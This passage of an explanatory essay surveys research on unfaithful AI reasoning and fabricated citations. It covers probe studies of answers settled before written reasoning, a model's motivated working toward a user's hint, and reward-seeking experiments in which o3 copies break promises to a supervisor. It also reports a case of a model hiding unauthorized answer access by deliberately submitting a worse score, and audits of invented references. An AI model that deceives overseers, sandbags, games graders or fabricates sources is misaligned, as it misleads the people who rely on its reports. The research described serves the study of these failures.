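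Halstead and Westover found that o3-mini made false claims much less often when the comment calling the number prime was removed, and they suggest that the comment had made the model more confident of its answer. This finding also doesn't hold for the two models in the table. The third and fourth rows differ only in that comment, and removing it made false claims slightly more common in both models. They also consider whether a request to check some 2,500 candidates by hand is so absurd that the model treats it as an invitation to pretend.

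Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, cited in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), describes a 2026 case in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. To hide this, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Outsiders now have less evidence for detecting such cases, because the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models show only a summary of their reasoning.

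### Three calculations traced inside a model

Even complete written reasoning may not match the computation behind it. In 2025 researchers traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, while it wrote out three short calculations. They approximated the network with "features", components that respond to something recognizable, such as the number 5 or the operation of dividing by 5. They then drew a graph of which features contributed to the next word.

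The first problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed the model taking the square root of 64, as its written working implied. The second required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, although it didn't have one, and the researchers found no sign that it had actually calculated its answer.

The third problem used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. According to the graph, the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5, the number it was about to multiply by. A reader couldn't tell this from the text, because 0.8 is a plausible value (the true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians) and 5 × 0.8 does equal 4.

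The researchers confirmed this by suppressing the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5", which made the model less likely to write 0.8. They also confirmed it by changing the answer that the user suggested, a test that requires no access to the model's internals. In the cosine problem, the working changed so that it always ended at the suggestion, whereas in the square-root problem the model still got the correct answer.

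The multiplication in the third calculation therefore does not support the answer, because it would have confirmed whatever the user suggested. If the user had suggested 3, the cosine needed would have been 0.6, since 5 × 0.6 = 3.

The evidence about the made-up cosine is weaker. The method captures only part of what the network does, so the researchers couldn't rule out that they had missed a calculation. For instance, the model might have used the fact that cosines of arbitrary numbers are most often close to 1 or −1. The researchers had also chosen all three problems with a clear idea of what they would find, and they couldn't explain why the model used the user's hint at all.

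When given a multiple-choice question with a hint, a model may switch to the hinted option and justify it without mentioning the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to detect this behavior in several families of models. The probes could predict it before the model had written any reasoning, and could identify it even when the text gave little sign of it.

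### Answers that come before the reasoning

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions often determine their answer before they write any reasoning, even when nobody has suggested one.

Boppana and colleagues tracked this through the reasoning of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on questions with four options. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final choice, both by using a probe on its internal activity and by cutting the reasoning short and making it choose immediately. For comparison, a monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) was given only the text so far and used to identify which option, if any, the model had settled on. If the probe can predict the choice and the monitor can't, the model's internal activity already indicates a choice that its written reasoning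 does not yet show.

On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started close to chance and generally improved together. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor gained accuracy during the reasoning, where 0 means the rates were the same. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text did not fully match its internal activity.

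Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. When smaller models from the DeepSeek-R1 family answered the recall questions, their final choices were harder to predict at the start. For the smallest model, the probe's accuracy was near chance at first and became high only in the second half of the reasoning.

One recall question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. As soon as DeepSeek-R1 had read the question, the probe gave one option a probability of over 90%. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times while the probe's estimate stayed the same.

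If such text contributes nothing to the answer, the model could stop earlier. Boppana and colleagues report that stopping once the probe was confident enough reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. The reductions depend on the confidence required, and were 68% and 50%, respectively, at settings that kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's original accuracy.

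They also asked whether second thoughts in the text, such as backtracking or a sudden realization, were just for show. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1 to recall questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. About 2.0% of the steps in these responses contained a second thought, compared with 4.5% in the others. Second thoughts were therefore less than half as common when the model appeared to have nothing to reconsider, which is evidence that many of them are genuine. But these figures don't support the abstract's stronger claim that second thoughts occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, since steadily confident responses still had one in about every fifty steps.

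The timing is also inconsistent. On recall questions, but not on the science questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's confidence as at other times. GPT-OSS tended to reconsider before the jump, so writing down its second thoughts may have helped to change the answer. These patterns shifted substantially when the researchers varied the length of the window and the size of jump they counted.

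### Counting the steps after the answer

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each reasoning step, they used the model's intermediate layers to estimate the probability it gave to the correct answer. They counted a step as a match if this probability was above 0.3 and the correct answer had appeared in the text, or if neither was true. On average, 61.9% of steps matched, but the rate varied widely by task. It was 91% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of explicit logic problems and 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of planning problems.

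Li and colleagues' software sorted the disagreements into types. Of the cases it flagged, 58.0% were "confabulated steps", in which the estimated probability hardly changed. The researchers interpret most of these as text the model wrote after it had settled on its answer.

They tested this by changing the text. Replacing the confabulated steps left the accuracy of the final answers essentially unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps lowered it more. When they cut the reasoning short at a confabulated step and made the model answer, accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut it at a random step. These tests are stronger evidence than the probabilities alone, because they measure how much the text contributed to the answer.

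But the 58.0% is a share of flagged cases, which can overlap, so it doesn't measure how much of all reasoning comes after the decision. The check on the text is also crude. A response that lists the options mentions the right one before choosing it, and if the model is still undecided at that step, the step counts as a disagreement. The method follows only the correct answer, so it can't detect a model that settles early on a wrong one.

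### Why an early answer isn't necessarily deceptive

Suppose a model recognizes at once that 17 × 24 is 408, then writes 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408. The answer came first, but the working still supports it and would have exposed a wrong answer. Teachers often explain solutions this way. The working in the traced cosine problem would have fitted any suggested answer. The answer came before the working in both cases, so knowing when the model settled on it doesn't distinguish them.

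A model can also switch answers after a confident start. One recall question in Boppana and colleagues' study was what a line of code would print in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the option that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that option rose to 90%. At step 38, the model's text identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option, so stopping the model at 90% would have produced the wrong answer.

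Li and colleagues found that written reasoning improved accuracy most where the text and the estimated probability agreed least. The correlation was moderate (−0.42) and depended heavily on the planning problems, but it is another reason not to take poor timing as a sign that the text is useless.

A model's claim to have run code on a laptop is a false statement about an event. It is less clear whether "I need to recall the term" is false when a probe can already predict the answer. The probe shows that the information is present somewhere in the network, but not that the model could have reported it.

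Boppana and colleagues suggest an explanation that involves no aim to mislead. Outcome rewards favour relevant, mostly true text because it helps the model reach right answers, but they don't reward the model for being brief or stating its conclusion early. Long deliberation over an easy question can still mislead readers who take it as a sign that the question was hard or that the model was unsure.

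### What training changes

These comparisons mostly examine finished models, so they can't show whether training caused the mismatch. Anthropic tracked an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet during reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. It measured faithfulness as how often the model's reasoning acknowledged a hint the model had used. Faithfulness rose substantially at first, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In that run, outcome rewards made the model acknowledge hints more often, but it still didn't mention most of the hints it used.

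Li and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 with versions of the same models trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. Agreement between text and internal activity barely changed in the smallest pair, rose by 5.6 points in the middle one and fell by 10.6 in the largest, mostly because of a single set of questions. The share of flagged cases that were confabulated steps rose from 53.0% to 57.9% in the smallest pair but fell from 57.6% to 37.4% in the largest. If training for reasoning always made models write more text after they had decided, that share should have risen in both pairs. But the trained versions learned largely by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, so the comparison provides little evidence about reinforcement learning itself.

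An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, addresses training pressure more directly. Højmark and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to do what it believes its grader wants. They used copies of o3 saved at several stages of a training run that was meant to make it more capable and included no safety training.

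The researchers trained copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that described the preferences of the grader and of OpenAI's leadership as fact. Telling a model in the prompt what the grader wants is unreliable, because the model may recognize a test. One copy was trained on documents saying that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. Both sets of documents include both preferences, so a difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preference the model follows.

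Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The table shows how often the copies broke this promise, based on about 300 attempts in each case.

| Stage of training | Grader said to reward completion (%) | Grader said to reward honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

In the last row, the copy of the late model that believed the grader rewards honesty lied 9% of the time, and the copy that believed it rewards completion lied 87% of the time. The late model had broken its promise nearly as often as the second copy before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion changed little, while believing that it rewards honesty prevented most of the lying. In the early model, both sets of documents reduced lying well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that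 this is because so much of the text is about honesty.

The gap between the two beliefs grew during training, from 16 points to 78. In a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

The researchers ran similar tests with features of coding style, which bear more closely on pseudo-rigor. Some invented documents said that the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double ones, a choice that doesn't affect whether a Python program works. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Its choices between the other authorities changed much less. In one transcript, the late model recalled that the grader rewards single quotation marks and used them for every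 piece of text in its program. A model that does this might also add citations or case splits for a grader it believes likes them, but the researchers didn't test that.

Their companion post on OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguishes this tendency, which it calls reward-seeking, from reward hacking. A model can hack a reward through a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about a grader. But the two seem related. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests, the researchers measured an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour on one style feature, compared with 33 in the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

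The evidence that reward-seeking increases during training comes from a single run, and the tests were mostly short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unmeasured ways. The cheating models had learned from unit tests, so their results don't show what a verifier that checks coherence would do.

Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5, whose unwritten reasoning about graders became more common during training. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this reasoning, the model earned less reward. The behaviours that became rarer with the suppression were mostly habits of style and presentation that graders encourage.

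## Fabricated references in published work

The charger estimate cited "Harlow and Pike (2021)" for the ratio on which the whole answer depended. If that paper doesn't exist, the citation is a simple form of pseudo-rigor. Fabricated references are also easy to count, because a program can look up a title without following the argument around it. In 2026 two groups checked the references in millions of papers this way.

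### A hundred and eleven million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

A program first searched for each title in an index built from two large scholarly databases and found 95.1% of them. A language model then excluded references to non-academic material and repaired titles that the program had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. The researchers looked these up in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a clear match or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

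Some references failed this test long before chatbots existed, usually because they were badly formatted or the databases didn't cover the source. The researchers therefore measure how far the unmatched share has risen above the stable level it held until late 2022, and attribute the excess to language models, without labelling any particular reference as fabricated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

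Zhao and colleagues call this figure conservative, since a reference with a real title passes even if its other details are wrong. The Google Scholar step probably also misses some fabrications, because Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that exist only as entries in other papers' reference lists. An invented title can therefore pass once several papers have copied it. But the method would overcount fabrications if ordinary careless errors have also increased since 2022, because the excess would include that increase.

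Most of the affected papers have only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by 0.1 points. Bad references were most common in computer science and the social sciences, in papers by small teams, and in papers whose wording suggested heavy use of AI. The affected papers also had less experienced authors. On SSRN, their last authors had published 73% fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable papers.

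The invented references often named prominent people. When the names matched real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than the researchers named in comparable genuine references. A well-known name probably makes an invented title harder to doubt.

Moderators and journals removed few of these references. arXiv's moderators don't systematically check reference lists, though the manuscripts they rejected had 4.5 times the fabrication rate of those they accepted. An estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references still got through moderation. The researchers also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the fabrications were still there.

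### The biomedical audit

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the other audit, *Fabricated citations*, in The Lancet in May 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), it covered 2,471,758 papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, from January 2023 to February 2026. The researchers checked only the references that had a PubMed identifier (a number that points to a record in a medical database), which were 97.1 million of the 125.6 million.

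CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how researchers identified fabricated references. A program fetched the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference. Filters then removed mismatches that had innocent explanations, such as abbreviated titles. The researchers searched PubMed, Google Scholar and two other databases for the remaining references. They classified a reference as fabricated if it was in none of them, and as an error if the paper existed but had a different identifier.

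They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The system's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flags is probably a false alarm. They did not estimate how many fabrications it missed.

Fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of papers affected is lower because one paper can contain several. One paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 (about 36 per 10,000) did in early 2026.

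Publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers by February 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Some of those papers had been out for only a few weeks.

In the same article, critics and defenders of the audit disagree about how much a single fabricated reference matters. Two former journal editors think any paper with one should be retracted. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions. His example is a paper on a surgical technique in which 18 of 30 references were invented, each fitted to the narrow topic and attributed to real urologists. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, objects that the audit didn't separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from incidental ones. His distinction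 is close to the removal test for pseudo-rigor. Neither audit applied it, so their counts include references that a paper could lose without damage to its argument.

### Comparing the two rates

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of the published rate | Share of references | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
| What counts as fabricated | Rise in unmatched titles since 2022 | A reference with a PubMed identifier that is in no database |
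| PubMed Central in 2025, as published | 0.27% (August) | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| The same, per 10,000 references | 27 | about 1.3 |

The last row gives both rates per reference. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers is about 1.3 per 10,000 references. The other audit's rate for the same archive is roughly 20 times as high.

Much of the difference probably comes from the identifiers. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier, so Topaz and colleagues could find it only if a person or a publisher's software had attached another paper's identifier to the reference. They skipped 28 million references without identifiers, and a reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article argued that the most blatant fakes are probably among these. If so, the Lancet figure is a poor guide to the total. Its trend is still informative, and both groups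 found a steep rise from mid-2024.

### What the rise can't reveal

Neither audit can show whether training against a verifier caused the fabrication, because the researchers don't know which model, if any, wrote a given reference or how its developer trained it. Topaz and colleagues also allow for deliberate misconduct, changes in what PubMed Central indexes, and paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts. In one surgical journal, 11 papers with the same two core authors contained 15 fabricated references.

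The rate in published work also depends on how many authors use models and how many of them check the output. If models supplied five times as many references and half as large a share were invented, two and a half times as many invented references would be published. Something like this may have happened. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of the references it gave and GPT-4 fabricated 18%.

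### How a model writes a reference to nothing

A model without a search tool generates the names, year and title in a reference the same way it generates any other text. It has learned from millions of examples what a reference looks like and which words suit which field. But no pattern determines which title belongs to which author, so the model has to have memorized each pairing. When it hasn't, it can still generate text that looks like a reference.

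In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible but wrong title about algorithms or machine learning. The chatbots dated the dissertation to 2002, 2005 and 2007, but Kalai finished it in 2001.

The paper argues that such errors follow from the imitation stage of training. Suppose someone uses the model's own probabilities to sort a mixture of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false. Then, approximately,

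rate of errors when generating ≥ 2 × rate of errors when sorting

If the model can't tell true statements on a subject from false ones at all, it sorts half of them wrongly, and nearly everything it generates on that subject will be wrong. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the model's error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This result assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they tend to be after this stage, and it holds even if the training text contains no errors.

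References to obscure papers are presumably much like birthdays. If so, imitation alone is enough to make a model fabricate references, though a verifier could still affect how often it does so.

Whether models fabricate references also depends partly on whether they are asked for any. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a check of 69,557 references from ten commercial models. When nobody asked for references, none of 3,030 responses contained a formal one. The paper concludes that fabrication is "induced, not intrinsic", which overstates the result, because a model asked for sources doesn't have to invent them. But training a model with a rubric that awards points for sources amounts to asking for them at every step.

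The study also found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same reference. Different models evidently produce many of the same real references but rarely fabricate the same one.

### When a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Later training could teach models to admit that they don't know a source, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points if it guesses and gets 0 if it admits ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers want high scores on these benchmarks, so they train models that guess.

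They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points and the 30% guess earns −1.8 on average, so the model does better to abstain.

A grader that doesn't look up references rewards guessing more than an ordinary test does, because an invented reference gets its points every time. On this point, the guessing argument is consistent with the main hypothesis.

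Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology*, reject the account. They argue that fabrication comes from the architecture of language models, which always compute a next word and can't tell internally when they lack the facts. In their view, rewards can change the style of the output but can't give models this ability, so only an outside check on truth will work. In their experiments, such a check prevented all false answers.

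Their success with an outside check doesn't show that rewards fail. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* replies that a model that must produce words can also produce "I don't know". That reply depends on whether a model has any usable signal of its own uncertainty. The paper cites work that found such signals in models' internal activity, which counts against the strong form of the objection. Both sides expect a model that has only imitated text to make things up.

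A more practical objection is that models may ignore the stated rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

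Larger models did somewhat better. Moon describes a later study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored worse than if they had always abstained. These results show that changing the instructions isn't enough. They don't show what would happen if developers trained models under the new scoring for a long time. Moon tried this on a small scale with one 7-billion-parameter model and got mixed results.

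### Forty-five footnotes

A citation of a real source can also contain fabricated details. In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer service and "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. GPTZero, a company that sells a tool for checking references, tried to trace all 45 footnotes in the report's case studies. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* reports that five were accurate, 28 seemed to refer to a real source but had a wrong title or other invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

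The investigators then compared the 33 traceable sources with the claims they were meant to support. Their verdicts, sorted by the quality of the reference, come out as follows:

| | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reference | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Garbled reference to a real source | 11 | 5 | 12 |

So only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim. The sample is very small, and one of the two failures may be a misplaced footnote, but a reference can be correct without supporting the claim it is cited for.

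In many of the failures, the report cited a real source about something else as evidence for AI agents. It described a Japanese railway using agents to recommend journeys and predict disruption, but the footnote led to a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. In the source for a claim about a Dutch telecoms company, the "agents" were human beings.

The organisations involved confirmed several of the errors. According to Swissinfo's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, a syndicated Financial Times story, the bank UBS called the statements about its use of agents "factually incorrect". The footnote for those statements correctly gave the title of a real article. The KPMG report also credited Greater Manchester's health service with using agents to triage patients and predict readmissions, apparently based on a press release about a tool for diagnosing lung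 cancer.

KPMG removed the report from its websites while it investigated, but by then trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated the report's claims. KPMG's spokesman did not explain how the errors arose. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of agentic AI and the tool supplied them whether or not they existed. The pattern of errors fits this, since a person would be unlikely to paraphrase title after title or to list a topic as an author. But GPTZero has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and its evidence includes results from its own AI detector.

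### Real sources that don't support the claim

Checking whether a reference exists is now easy. Abbonato (2026), for example, offers a free web tool that looks references up in three scholarly databases. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to run such checks before peer review. The checks would catch many of the fabrications that the two audits counted, but the UBS footnote would pass them.

Checking only whether references exist could also lead authors to replace invented references with irrelevant ones. Suppose a draft has 100 references, of which 70 support their claims, 15 are real but irrelevant, and 15 are invented. The author runs a checker and asks a model to replace the 15 invented references with real papers. If five of the replacements support their claims and ten are irrelevant, the number of invented references falls from 15 to zero, but the number of references that don't support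 their claims falls only from 30 to 25.

The evidence on whether this happens is indirect and comes mostly from models with search tools, which can cite pages they have retrieved. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by such systems and other commercial models were fabricated. It also quotes tests of whether the cited page supported the claim, in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Because those tests assumed that the page could be retrieved, the 6–22% of citations that failed did so for lack of support. On a separate set of 100 tasks from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

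These figures come from different tests, so they can't show that one failure replaced the other as search improved. They do show that models given real documents still make many unsupported claims. Kalai and colleagues expected search to solve only part of the problem, because a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing useful.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is much harder than checking whether the source exists, because the checker has to find the source, read it and compare it with the exact claim. Hosseini told Retraction Watch that real but inaccurate or biased citations are the bigger problem, and that researchers are far from being able to detect them.

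If developers used a check that cited papers exist as a training reward, a model would get the same reward for citing an irrelevant paper as for citing a relevant one, and irrelevant papers are usually easier to find. The incentive to cite an irrelevant paper would be strongest where no paper supports the claim, because the model could then get the reward only by doing so or by changing the claim.
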